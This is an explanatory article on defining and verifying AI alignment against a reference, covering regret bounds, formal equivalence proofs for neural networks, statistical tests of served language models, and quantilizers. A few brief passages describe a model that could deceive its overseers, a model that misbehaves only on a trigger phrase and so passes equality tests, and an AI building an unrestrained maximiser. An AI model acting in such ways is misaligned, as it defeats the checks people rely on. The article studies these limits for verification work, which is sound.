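# Alignment as a relation between an AI and a reference: definitions, verification methods and limits

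## What it means to judge an AI against a reference

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, or in keeping with what people value. Calling a system "aligned" compares it with something else, the *reference*, which may be its user's instructions, a written specification, another model that people already trust, or the choice a person would make after careful thought. Researchers would like to verify that an AI's choices track its reference without first working out what each choice will be, because a system that acts in many unfamiliar settings will make choices nobody has foreseen.

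IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that its programmers could not have written down a good move for every position. There are too many positions, and a program that replayed its programmers' ideas of a good move would have played no better than they did, and they were not world champions. Instead, they built a program that computes the consequences of moves for itself, so they could no longer foresee how it would answer, for instance, an attack on its king. They still had good grounds to believe that its moves would tend to steer the game towards positions the rules count as wins.

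A thought experiment in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, separates an observer's beliefs about a chess program's moves from their belief about who will win. Suppose the observer assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make. With twenty legal moves and no reason to favor any of them, each gets 5%. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves by drawing at random from these probabilities. On any given turn, the observer has the same forecast for both programs, yet expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move the observer considered unlikely is probably strong if Deep Blue plays it and probably a blunder if RandomBlue does. The observer's belief about the result therefore includes knowledge of how Deep Blue's moves relate to winning, which the forecast of moves lacks.

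Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that where perfect play is out of reach, a weaker agent cannot predict a stronger agent's exact moves, since anyone who could would play just as well. A reader of that entry correctly objects that a person with enough paper could work out every one of Deep Blue's moves by doing its computations by hand. The principle allows for this by excluding machine aid, but the objection shows that the obstacle is the amount of computation required. Anyone with a copy of an AI can run it to find out what it does on one input, but nobody can run it on every input it might meet, so a claim about its behavior on all inputs has to rest on something other than a list of actions.

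### Why "aligned" needs a second term

Weighing five tonnes is a property of one lorry, while being heavier is a relation between two, so "this lorry is heavier" is incomplete until someone names the other lorry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes properties as "one-place" or "monadic" and relations as having more than one place.

*2-Place and 1-Place Words* (Yudkowsky, 2008) shows what happens when people forget the second place in a relation, using old magazine covers on which alien monsters carry off human women. The artists drew as if attractiveness belonged to the woman alone, when it also depends on the admirer. Yudkowsky's remedy, taken from programming, is to fix one of the two inputs. Addition takes two numbers, but if the first is fixed at 2, it becomes a function that adds 2 to any number. Likewise, once somebody fixes the reference, "aligned with this specification"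 becomes an ordinary property of a system, and people with quite different values can agree on whether the system has it. Confusion arises when two people fix different references without saying so.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, find this confusion across the research literature. They treat alignment as a binary relation and ask what each research tradition wants to align, and with what. One tradition compares measurable behaviour on a task with the developer's intentions. Another compares deployed systems, including their social surroundings, with some outside standard of the public good. Researchers who worry about AI systems seizing control look at the outcomes a very capable future system would steer towards, and want those outcomes not to include a takeover. Both sides of the relation change from one tradition to the next, and progress in one can count as a setback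 in another. For example, training a model to make fewer false statements makes it more reliable and reduces the misinformation it spreads, but may also give it capabilities that help it deceive its overseers. Jha and colleagues have not measured that last effect and leave it as a question for experiment.

### Which reference, and whose

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, sorts the candidates for the simplest case, one person and one agent.

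| Reference | The agent does... | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the person tells it to do | Literalism: an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game circled endlessly and never finished the race |
| Expressed intentions | what the person means it to do | Intentions can be misinformed, irrational or harmful, and a fast system may have to act without any |
| Revealed preferences | what the person's behaviour shows they prefer | Many different goals fit the same behaviour, and people choose things that harm them |
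| Informed preferences | what the person would want if rational and informed | Nobody can observe these directly, and a rational, informed person may still want to harm others |
| Interests | what is objectively best for the person | One person's interest may be another's loss |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | Somebody has to choose the values, and it is unclear who has the right to |

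The choice of reference matters for verification as well as for ethics. A checker can read an instruction, and revealed preferences can be partly inferred from behaviour. Informed preferences are hypothetical, so checking an AI against them requires first building a model of the person. Any error in that model carries over into the verdict, and there are also disputes over what people would want if they were informed.

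Gabriel's list also leaves open whose instructions or values count. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that a system can be both well aligned relative to one group and misaligned relative to another. LaCroix's main example is predictive policing software, which learns from past arrests where to send patrols. Arrest records measure police activity better than they measure crime, so the software sends more patrols to districts with a history of heavy policing, which leads to more arrests and then more patrols. A police force might be content with such a system while the residents are not. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, similarly distinguish "direct" alignment with an AI's operator from "social" alignment with society at large. In one of their cases, a recommender system maximises engagement,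 as its operator wants, but makes politics more polarised.

LaCroix concludes that unqualified alignment is an incoherent idea for complex systems, and that the problem is one of governance rather than engineering alone. The first conclusion follows from treating alignment as a relation between an AI and a reference. The second still leaves the technical question of whether the system matches the reference an institution has chosen.

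Anyone judging an AI against a reference also has to choose that reference before seeing the results. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, imagines an AI that invents the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of the time, the AI did what people wanted. If transformers later caused severe harm, a standard based on eventual outcomes would relabel it as misaligned, and almost any bad result can look "unintended" in hindsight. Outcomes alone do not show whether a system is aligned, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one can happen to cause none.

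### Policy, reward function and regret

A small example makes the comparison exact. An AI books train journeys for a traveller. It meets two situations, a trip to a meeting and a holiday, and in each it can book the fast train or the cheap one. Its *policy* is the rule by which it maps each situation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Suppose this AI always books the fast train. The traveller's *reward function* scores the outcomes, and so represents what the traveller values:

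| | Fast train | Cheap train |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 10 | 4 |
| Holiday | 5 | 7 |

The best policy by these scores is the fast train for meetings and the cheap one for holidays. *Regret* is the value the traveller loses, by their own scores, from using the AI's policy instead of the best one. Here it is 0 for meetings and 7 − 5 = 2 for holidays. Suppose the traveller's employer cares only about fares, and scores every cheap booking 6 and every fast one 3. With the employer as the reference, the regret is 3 in both situations, although the AI has not changed.

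Where choices have lasting consequences, the value of a policy in a situation is the total reward it can expect from there on, with later rewards usually counting for less. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, build their definition of alignment on this. A policy π is ε-aligned with a reward function if

V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every situation s,

where V\*(s) is the most value any policy could obtain from s, and V^π(s) is the value π obtains, both by that reward function. The booking AI is 2-aligned with the traveller but not 1-aligned. The condition names no action. An AI that tossed a coin over holiday trains would have an expected regret of 1 and would satisfy the condition for ε = 2 as well, though nobody could say which train it would book.

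### What to compare, and how far the claim reaches

A definition of alignment has to settle three things: what it compares, what the reference is, and how far the claim reaches.

An AI can be compared with a reference on its outputs, values, delegated decisions or internal workings. For the booking AI, one could ask whether it books the trains the traveller would have booked; whether its goals lead to the same ranking of the trains as the traveller's; whether the traveller does better by handing the bookings over than by keeping them; or whether its internal computation weighs time against price as the traveller does. The answers can differ. For example, an AI that books fast trains because the railway pays it a commission will match the traveller's choices for every meeting while sharing none of the traveller's values.

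One cannot tell from a record of perfect behaviour which goals produced it, or what those goals would lead to in a new situation. As Gabriel notes, many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. Brown and colleagues give the extreme case of a reward function that scores everything zero, which makes every policy optimal. Korinek and Balwit describe goals and actions as two views of the same thing, because when an agent's goals are fully specified, one can work out its actions from its goals and its goals from its actions. The inference from actions to goals is much weaker than they suggest.

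A claim's reach may be every input, an average over some distribution of inputs, or one agent's expectation. If nine trips in ten are meetings, the booking AI's regret is 0.2 on average and 2 at worst. A *principal* is the person or agent who decides whether to hand a decision to the AI. A principal who thinks the next trip is equally likely to be a meeting or a holiday will expect a regret of 1. All three figures are correct for the same AI and the same reference.

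An average score can hide failures in the cases that matter most. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) compares two driving models trained to imitate people. Model A predicts human steering slightly better on wide, empty roads, and model B responds better to rare hazards. Because hazards are rare, A can get the better average score even though it is far more dangerous. The paper proposes splitting the intention behind the system into many requirements, each with its own situations and pass mark, and measuring the share of requirements the system violates. People can then choose how much weight to give hazards. The result is still an average, but over requirements, and it is only as good as the collection of requirements people thought to draw from.

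### Proof, test and judgement

People can hold any of these claims on different grounds, and the strongest is proof. A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a false statement, though it may fail to certify a true one. Mathematics is the model case because, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua observe, when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, a sound proof checker tests for exactly what people want. A proof about an AI covers every case in its statement, but only under its assumptions. For example, Brown and colleagues prove that a human can verify exact alignment for agents that act rationally on some reward function and score outcomes by features the human shares. The theorem does not cover agents that don't meet these conditions.

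A statistical test needs fewer assumptions about the system and gives a weaker conclusion. In *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, Li (2026) examines how often a model ranks two answers to the same prompt in the same order as a reference. The reference can be a group of people, a set of expert rules or a stronger model. With 95% confidence, 738 independent pairs are enough to estimate the rate of agreement to within 5 percentage points, and 4,612 are enough to estimate it to within 2 points. These sample sizes do not depend on the size of the model or on how it works. The estimate is valid only if the pairs come from the intended distribution, and it can be misleading if the labels are wrong or the model saw the test in training.

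A test of this size also reveals little about rare failures. If a system fails on one input in a thousand, a random sample of 738 will miss the failure about 48% of the time. Testing across many requirements takes more data. The simplest method that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua analyse estimates how far a system's violations across all requirements exceed those on its training requirements. With losses on a scale from 0 to 1, their formula gives a sample size of about 14,000 freshly drawn requirements for an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, though they also give a method that needs fewer examples.

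Deep Blue's programmers relied on expert judgement, inferring that the program was trying to win from their knowledge of how it chose its moves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare the designer of a general AI to an engineer who vouches for the safety of an aeroplane without knowing whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium. They concede that this sounds bad, but see no other kind of guarantee for a system that has to solve unforeseen problems. They distinguish such an assurance from wishful thinking by requiring a sound procedure, one that approves only systems that really are safe. Expert judgement seldom meets that standard, and it comes with no error rate. Deep Blue's programmers could judge unusually well because they had written the goal into the program themselves. Nobody writes the goals of a trained neural network in this way, so an expert who inspects one has less evidence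 to judge from.

### The main views

Researchers disagree about which relation to verify. Some try to prove that two networks give similar outputs across a whole range of inputs. Others start with a policy that people already trust and limit how far the AI may depart from it. Others compare values; Brown and colleagues, for example, want the AI's policy to have low regret under the reference's reward function. Decision theorists ask when a principal should expect to gain by letting the AI decide, and related formal results concern trust in agents whose actions the principal cannot foresee. Others use a *reflective human proxy* as the reference, which is a model or definition of what a person would choose after careful thought and with good information. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks compare an AI's internal workings with those of a simpler algorithm. Two disputes affect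 all of these views. The first is whether a trained network has choices or values to which any of these relations could apply. The second concerns theorems on undecidability and computational hardness. Großmann cites them against any general guarantee of alignment, but researchers disagree about how much they rule out in practice.

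## Proving that two networks give similar outputs

Program verification gives the most literal reading of the claim that an AI tracks its reference. The reference is a second neural network that people already trust, and the AI tracks it if the two networks' outputs stay within a stated distance of each other on every input in a stated region. Engineers already have a use for such a claim. Before putting a network on a small device they often compress it, by rounding its weights or deleting some of them, and they want to know that the smaller network still behaves like the original. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, write the condition for a reference f, a new network f′ and a region X of inputs as

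|f′(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in X.

A proof of this condition covers the whole region, and nobody has to work out the new network's output on any particular input.

### Statements about more than one run

Most verification concerns one run of a program at a time. For example, a single run can disprove the statement "this network never gives a loan above €50,000". Disproving "similar applicants get similar loans" takes two runs, in which similar applicants get dissimilar loans. Computer scientists call a statement that relates several runs a *hyperproperty*, and if two runs are always enough to show a violation, they call it a *2-safety property*. *Relational verification* means proving such statements.

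*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) explains why checking a claim about all inputs tends to require comparing more than one run of the network. Verifiers of image classifiers usually start from a known picture, say of a seven, and prove that every slightly altered copy also gets the label "seven". Since the right label is known, one run on an altered copy is enough to expose a failure. For an arbitrary picture the right label is unknown, so the verifier can only compare the network's answers on neighbouring pictures. Requiring neighbours always to get the same label would be too strong, because any picture can be changed into any other in small steps, so the network would have to give every picture the same label. A workable definition has to allow small changes in the scores, or exempt inputs near a boundary between labels.

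*Self-composition* combines two copies of a network into one larger network that takes a pair of inputs and returns a pair of outputs. A statement about two runs of the original network then becomes a statement about one run of the larger network, which an ordinary verifier can check. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues used this method with the existing tool Marabou in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) to check robustness and fairness, where fairness means that changing only an applicant's age or gender does not change the decision. Boetius and Leue attach two small hand-built networks to the copies. One generates exactly the pairs of inputs that need comparing, and the other returns a non-negative number exactly when the outputs meet the condition being checked.

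The same construction works for an AI and a separate reference. Both networks receive the same input, and a final layer subtracts one output from the other. The verifier has to show that this combined network never produces a number larger than ε.

### Following the difference

In practice, general-purpose verifiers do badly on such combined networks, and a small example shows why. The most common non-linear component in the networks these tools handle is the ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the reference computes ReLU(x) and the AI computes ReLU(x + 0.1), with x between −1 and 1.

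A verifier that bounds each network separately computes a range of 0 to 1 for the reference's output and 0 to 1.1 for the AI's. These ranges allow the AI to give 0 when the reference gives 1, or 1.1 when the reference gives 0, so the verifier computes a range of −1 to 1.1 for the difference (AI minus reference). Neither extreme can happen, because both networks receive the same x, but the separate ranges don't capture that constraint.

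The alternative method follows the difference between the two networks' values through the network. Before the ReLU, the AI's value is larger than the reference's by exactly 0.1. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or widens the gap between them, so after it the difference lies between 0 and 0.1. These bounds are exact because the difference is 0.1 for every positive x and 0 for every x below −0.1.

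If the tolerance is 0.2, this second method proves the claim at once. The first method can prove it only by cutting the range of x into about a dozen pieces and bounding the networks separately on each. The number of pieces grows with the number of inputs, so a network with five inputs could need hundreds of thousands.

Paulsen and colleagues also compared a network with an exact copy of itself, an even simpler case because the true difference is zero everywhere. ReluVal, a leading verifier at the time, ran for several hours without proving that the two copies agreed, and another, DeepPoly, could not have proved it in any amount of time. Their own tool, ReluDiff, proved it in less than a second.

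### ReluDiff and its test on rounded networks

ReluDiff was the first tool built to follow differences this way. It requires two networks with the same layout, so that every neuron in one has a counterpart in the other, and works through both layer by layer.

The difference that reaches a neuron through one connection has two sources. Some of it comes from earlier layers, and the new network's weight scales it up or down. The rest appears because the two weights on this connection differ. If s is the value of the reference's neuron, δ the difference so far, and w and w′ the old and new weights, the contribution is

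w′ · δ + (w′ − w) · s.

Suppose an input lies between 4 and 6, and rounding has changed the weight on its connection from 1.9 to 2. The two networks receive the same input, so δ is 0 and the connection contributes a difference of 0.4 to 0.6.

ReluDiff adds up these contributions and then applies the ReLU. If both neurons are positive across the whole region, the difference passes through unchanged, and if both are negative, it becomes zero. ReluDiff uses a separate formula for each of the remaining cases, in which one neuron is positive and the other negative, or the sign of at least one depends on the input.

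ReluDiff compares the range of the difference at the output with ε. If the range is within ε, the proof is complete. If not, the range may overestimate the true difference, so ReluDiff tests some inputs for a violation. If it finds none, it splits the region in two and repeats the process on each half. It splits along the input that most affects the difference between the networks, which is often not the input that most affects either network's output. The process ends in a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no verdict.

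Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks, rounding the weights of each from 32 bits to 16. Forty-five came from ACAS Xu, a set built to advise pilots on how to avoid another aircraft. Three read handwritten digits from MNIST, and one recognised activities such as walking from a smartphone's motion sensors. The networks had between 300 and 4,096 hidden neurons. With 30 minutes for each problem, ReluDiff proved 745 of the 842 problems, while the better of the two older tools proved 413.

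Failures were most common on large networks when many inputs could vary. On the largest digit network, ReluDiff solved all 100 problems in which three pixels could take any value and the rest stayed fixed. When every pixel could shift by up to 3 grey levels out of 255, it solved only 22 of 100.

### From close scores to the same decision

Two networks can give nearly the same scores and still recommend different actions. An ACAS Xu network scores five manoeuvres and recommends the one with the lowest score. If the reference's two lowest scores are −0.02 for "weak left" and −0.01 for "weak right", and the new network swaps them, each score changes by only 0.01. That is well within the tolerance of 0.05 that Paulsen and colleagues used for these networks, but the new network recommends turning the aircraft right instead of left.

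*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies a second condition, *Top-1 equivalence*, which requires both networks to choose the same label on every input in the region. Its tool, VeryDiff, can check either condition. VeryDiff describes the possible values of each neuron as a *zonotope*, which is a central value plus a sum of terms, each a fixed coefficient times an unknown between −1 and 1. Neurons share these unknowns, so the description captures how their values vary together. In the ReLU example, x is one such unknown. Before the ReLU, the reference's value is x and the AI's is 0.1 + x, so the unknown cancels and the difference is 0.1.

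VeryDiff carries three zonotopes through the layers, one for each network and one for the difference between the two, which starts at zero. It handles the linear part of each layer exactly. At a ReLU whose state depends on the input, it may have to add a new unknown to cover its approximation error. If the final bounds are too loose, it splits the input region, as ReluDiff does.

Teuber and colleagues expected tighter bounds on the difference to help prove Top-1 equivalence too, but in their experiments, tracking the difference made those proofs slower. This is because the region usually includes inputs on which the reference's two best labels are almost tied. Even a tiny difference could change the top label there, so showing that the difference is tiny doesn't prove that the two networks choose the same label.

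They solved this with a *confidence condition*. Classifiers usually turn their scores into probabilities, and the highest probability is the network's confidence. VeryDiff can restrict the claim to inputs on which the reference's confidence is at least δ. On those inputs, the reference's top score leads every other score by at least ln(δ/(1 − δ)), which is about 2.2 when δ is 0.9 and about 4.6 when δ is 0.99. If the verifier proves that the new network never reduces a lead by more than 2 points, then both networks choose the same label wherever the reference is at least 90% confident.

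Teuber and colleagues tested the idea on networks that sort particle jets at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where strict time limits make smaller networks attractive. They pruned the networks by removing some connections or neurons, then retrained them. VeryDiff proved confidence-based equivalence in 77 cases, against 18 for the leading general-purpose verifier, α,β-CROWN. On problems that both solved, VeryDiff was typically more than 300 times faster. It also proved that scores were close in 150 ACAS Xu cases, against 121 for α,β-CROWN, and in 352 digit cases, against 175. But α,β-CROWN found more real violations in the digit networks, 110 against 62. Some of VeryDiff's proofs also guaranteed very little, because for three of the collider networks it could establish agreement only where the reference's confidence was at least 99.99999%.

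### Comparing two runs of one network

ReluDiff and VeryDiff compare two different networks on the same input. RaVeN, RACoon and SABRE compare runs of a single network on different inputs, so they have no outside reference, and a network that is consistently wrong can pass. They can still help compare an AI with a reference by extending a spot check to nearby inputs. Suppose the AI and the reference differ by 0.02 on one tested input, and a verifier proves that each network's output changes by at most 0.05 within a small neighbourhood of that input. Then the two networks differ by at most 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.12 throughout the neighbourhood.

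RaVeN starts from two inputs that may differ by a small amount in each coordinate. Both runs use the same weights, so a linear layer multiplies the difference by those weights. The ReLU is harder, and RaVeN bounds the difference after it with two straight lines, as Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. If the difference before the ReLU can range from −1 to 1, these lines allow a difference from −0.5 to 0.5 afterwards even when the two values going in are equal and the true difference is 0. Such errors build up over the layers, so RaVeN may report violations that do not exist.

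SABRE, which Fukuda and colleagues presented in August 2026, reduces this error by splitting the problem into two cases based on the difference between a neuron's values in the two runs. In one case the first run's value is at least as large as the second's, and in the other it is at most as large. Earlier verifiers split on whether a single neuron's input is positive or negative. Each of SABRE's cases excludes part of the area that RaVeN's lines wrongly include, and in the example above, equal values now give a difference of exactly 0. In a tiny demonstration network, splitting on an ordinary neuron narrowed the bounds on the output difference to −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting on a difference narrowed them to −0.067 and 0.15.

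Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems. The networks came from ACAS Xu, MNIST, CIFAR (small photographs of objects and animals) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). They ran RaVeN on every problem first, then ran the splitting methods only on the problems it left unsolved.

| Networks | Neurons | Problems | Time limit | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by the better method that splits ordinary neurons |
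|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 7 minutes | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 10 minutes | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 10 minutes | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR | 4,862 | 158 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 9 | 33 | 24 |

RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 of the 817 problems, or 39%. SABRE did worse than ordinary splitting on CIFAR, and the gap came from the problems in which the two inputs were closest together. Fukuda and colleagues attribute this to the CIFAR network having many neurons that could be either on or off, so each split improves the result only slightly. When they allowed the inputs to differ by three grey levels instead of one, SABRE solved 8 problems and ordinary splitting solved 4.

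They call these problems "global robustness", but the term overstates what the proofs cover for the image networks. Both inputs had to lie within 2 to 12 grey levels, out of 256, of one starting picture, so each proof covers only slightly altered versions of that picture.

RACoon handles runs that share a disturbance, such as a smudge on a camera lens that affects every photograph in the same way. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) gives the example of two pictures. One smudge may make the network misread the first and another may make it misread the second, even though no single smudge does both. A verifier that examines each picture separately can show only that each can be misread, not whether the same smudge can cause both errors. RACoon replaces each ReLU with straight-line bounds and adjusts their slopes for both runs together,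 so that the bounds are tight for the question about a shared smudge. An exact calculation would need an extra integer variable for every undecided ReLU in every run, and its computing time can grow exponentially with the number of such variables.

### Network size and the size of the region

Proofs that cover a network's whole input space exist only for much smaller networks. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) adapts VeryDiff's method to compare two runs of one network, in a tool called TwoSafe. The tool was tested on a network with 500 ReLUs that recognises activities from 561 sensor readings. In about 1.4 seconds, it proved that if the network is at least 60% confident about an input, changing each reading by up to 0.001 cannot change the label. The proof covers every combination of readings in their normal range. The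 earlier tool for this kind of confidence-based claim had handled at most 15 ReLUs.

Depth made the task much harder. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs in six layers, a similar proof at 70% confidence took nearly two hours, almost the whole time limit, even though it covered only part of the input space. With larger changes to the sensor readings (up to 0.01), TwoSafe ran out of memory at 60% confidence. At that level, it took 11 seconds to find a counterexample to a weaker version of the claim, which requires agreement only when the network is confident about *both* inputs.

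Language models are far beyond this range. ReluDiff's largest network had about four million weights, while the largest language models have a trillion or more, some 250,000 times as many. The largest network in SABRE's evaluation had 9,518 neurons, roughly twice as many as the largest in ReluDiff's six years earlier, though the two tools prove different things. Verification is computationally hard in the worst case, so faster computers alone are unlikely to close this gap.

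Language models pose other obstacles besides size. These tools are built for networks made of linear layers and ReLUs that take a fixed list of numbers as input. A language model takes text of varying length, uses more complicated components, and feeds each word it produces back in as input. It is also unclear what region of inputs a proof should cover. For pictures, it can cover small changes to every pixel, since these leave the picture looking much the same, but a small change to text can reverse its meaning, as adding the word "not" to an instruction does.

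Engineers can prove that two implementations of the same very large model compute the same function, for example when one of them spreads the work over many processors. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) surveys tools that check this. TrainVerify does so for the distributed training of large language models. Other tools rewrite one implementation's calculations step by step, using rules that preserve their meaning, until they match the other's. These checks work at scale because both implementations use the same weights, so a tool can reason about the structure of the calculation and ignore the particular numbers. They can catch programming mistakes, but they cannot show that a model still behaves like its earlier version after further training has changed its weights.

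### Testing whether two language models are the same

To compare language models with different weights, people have to rely on samples of their outputs. This matters in practice because companies sell access to named models over the internet, and customers see only the text that comes back. A provider can save money by quietly serving a smaller model, or the same model with its weights rounded to fewer bits.

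Gao and colleagues introduced *model equality testing*, a statistical method for comparing a provider's model with a trusted copy. The tester sends the same prompts to both, collects the answers, and calculates how likely a difference this large would be if all the answers came from the same source. If the probability is below a chosen level, often 5%, the tester rejects the claim that the models are the same. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), Gao and colleagues audited services offering Meta's Llama models and found that a third deviated from the reference weights.

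Later tests need less data or less access. *One Token Is Enough* identifies models from single-word answers, using the fact that language models are bad at choosing at random: asked for a random number, each model has its own favourites. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) considers a provider that diverts only some of its traffic to a cheaper model. If a share ε of the queries goes to the substitute, and a share q of the substitute's answers give it away, then the number of queries needed to catch it with a probability of at least 1 − δ is about

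ln(1/δ) / (εq).

If the provider diverts 10% of queries and 30% of the substitute's answers are recognisable, about 100 queries give a 95% chance of catching the substitution. If only 3% are recognisable, it takes about 1,000 queries. In the same study, whether a test could detect a model with rounded weights depended on the model and on the prompts.

The newest of these tests, *API-TAIL* (October 2026), allows for the fact that an honest provider's answers can also vary. A setting called temperature controls how random a model's choices are, and different serving software can change the output even when the weights and settings are fixed. *API-TAIL* needs one answer to each prompt. It first estimates the temperature that best fits the whole batch of answers, then calculates how probable each answer is under the claimed model and counts the improbable ones. Too many of them suggest a different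 model. The tester doesn't have to generate comparison answers for each prompt, but does need to be able to calculate the claimed model's probabilities.

A rejection is good evidence that two models differ, but a pass is much weaker evidence that they are the same. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied model equality testing to unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass should not count as a certificate of honest service, because it concerns only the samples tested. A model that misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular phrase will pass any test whose prompts omit that phrase.

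Some tests estimate how far apart two models are, which is more informative than a pass alone. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) proposes one that compares a language model's output with a fully known reference, a simple probabilistic machine for generating text. With high probability, the test rejects any model whose distribution is further than ε from the reference's, where the distance is the sum of the differences in probability over all possible texts. But a small total distance can still allow a serious failure. If ε is 0.01, a text that the reference never produces could make up 0.5% of the model's output, or 5,000 responses a day for a model that answers a million queries a day.

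Such a test also detects differences without showing whether they matter. A model's output distribution changes whether the provider introduces a bug or fixes a dangerous one.

### When the reference is wrong, or worse than the AI

A proof of similarity is only as valuable as the reference. Suppose the reference's output is wrong by 1 on some input, and a verifier has proved that the AI's output is within 0.1 of the reference's. The proof then guarantees that the AI is wrong by at least 0.9 on that input. Teuber and colleagues explicitly treat the reference as trustworthy, including its confidence. If the reference is confidently wrong about some group of inputs, VeryDiff's confidence condition requires the new network to agree with it on those inputs.

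The opposite problem arises when the AI is better than its reference. If Deep Blue's programmers had used an earlier, weaker chess program as the reference and required Deep Blue to choose the same moves, it would have failed at every position where it found a better move. The condition measures only how far apart two outputs are, so an improvement and a mistake of the same size count the same. A larger tolerance allows bigger improvements but also bigger mistakes. If the reference is wrong by 1, the tolerance must be at least 1 for the AI to give the correct answer, and that tolerance also allows the AI to be wrong by 2.

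This approach therefore suits cases where the reference already does the job and people want to change the network's size or speed, for example, while keeping its behaviour. Anyone who can run the reference then knows the AI's output to within ε. This guarantee is strong, but it requires the AI to be predictable, so an AI that people want because it can find answers they could not have found will not meet it.

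Closeness can still support a claim about value if the outputs are scores for the available actions. If every score the AI gives is within ε of the reference's, and both choose the highest-scoring action, the AI's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best one by the reference's scores. The regret from any one decision is small even when the two networks choose differently. The same reasoning applies in the ACAS Xu example, where the networks choose the lowest score, and turning right instead of left is 0.01 worse by the reference's scores. This bound fails for an ordinary classifier because its scores reflect how likely each label is, not how harmful a mistake would be. A classifier may give "stop sign" and "speed-limit sign" almost equal scores, though confusing the two could kill someone.

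Guarantees of this kind also weaken when developers update a model repeatedly. If the outputs of each of ten successive versions are within 0.05 of the previous version's, the tenth version's outputs may be as much as 0.5 away from the original's. Checking every version against the original prevents this drift, but rules out any improvement that changes the outputs by more than the tolerance.

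## Limiting how far an AI departs from a trusted policy

A less rigid condition lets an AI choose differently from its reference, but limits how much more often it may take any given action. Let π₀ be a *trusted policy*, such as the behaviour of a careful human expert, and let π be the AI's policy. The condition is

π(a|s) ≤ k · π₀(a|s) for every action a in every situation s,

where k is a number fixed in advance. With k = 2, the AI may take an action at most twice as often as the expert would, and may never take an action the expert would never take.

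This cap limits the harm the AI can do. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. In a given situation, the AI's expected cost is

Σ π(a)c(a) ≤ Σ k · π₀(a)c(a) = k · Σ π₀(a)c(a),

which is k times the expert's expected cost. The proof uses nothing about c except that it is never negative, so the bound also covers harms that nobody has thought of. The converse holds too. If the AI took some action more than k times as often as the expert, a cost that fell only on that action would break the bound.

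Suppose the traveller in the earlier example has a human assistant who books the fast train for 30% of holidays. Each of those bookings adds 2 points of regret for the traveller, so the assistant's expected regret is 0.6 per holiday. An AI with k = 2 may book the fast train for at most 60% of holidays, so its expected regret is at most 1.2. Under the same cap, the employer, who cares only about fares, does at most twice as badly as with the assistant. Neither guarantee requires predicting which train the AI will book.

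The bound does not work for costs that can be negative. If an expert's actions gain 10 half the time and lose 10 the other half, their expected cost is zero, so the bound is zero for any k. But with k = 2 the AI could choose only the losing actions, which have an expected cost of 10. The bound therefore has to count harms separately from benefits. It is also weak where ordinary actions already carry large risks.

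### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, a decision rule that meets this condition. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer ranks the trusted policy's actions by how well they serve the AI's goal, then picks at random from the best fraction q. For q = 0.01, one can approximate this by drawing 1,000 actions from the trusted policy and choosing one of the best ten at random.

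Dropping the other 99% of the probability makes each remaining action 100 times as likely as before, so k = 1/q. If the trusted policy causes a disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes it at most one time in ten thousand. The quantilizer reaches that limit if the AI's goal is badly specified and ranks the disastrous action near the top. An AI that always took the highest-ranked action could then cause the disaster every time.

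No other rule with the same cap does better than a quantilizer by the AI's own ranking, because the best any such rule can do is raise the probability of the top actions to the limit and drop the rest. MIRI also considers the risk that an AI content with "good enough" results might build a second AI that maximises without restraint. A quantilizer is unlikely to build one if the trusted policy would very rarely do so.

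### Many choices in a row

The guarantee weakens when a harm depends on a series of choices, because the ratios multiply. If the AI can be up to 1.1 times as likely as the expert to take each step, it can be up to about 13,800 times (1.1¹⁰⁰) as likely to take a particular path of 100 steps. A disaster with a one-in-a-million chance under the expert could then happen 1.4% of the time under the AI.

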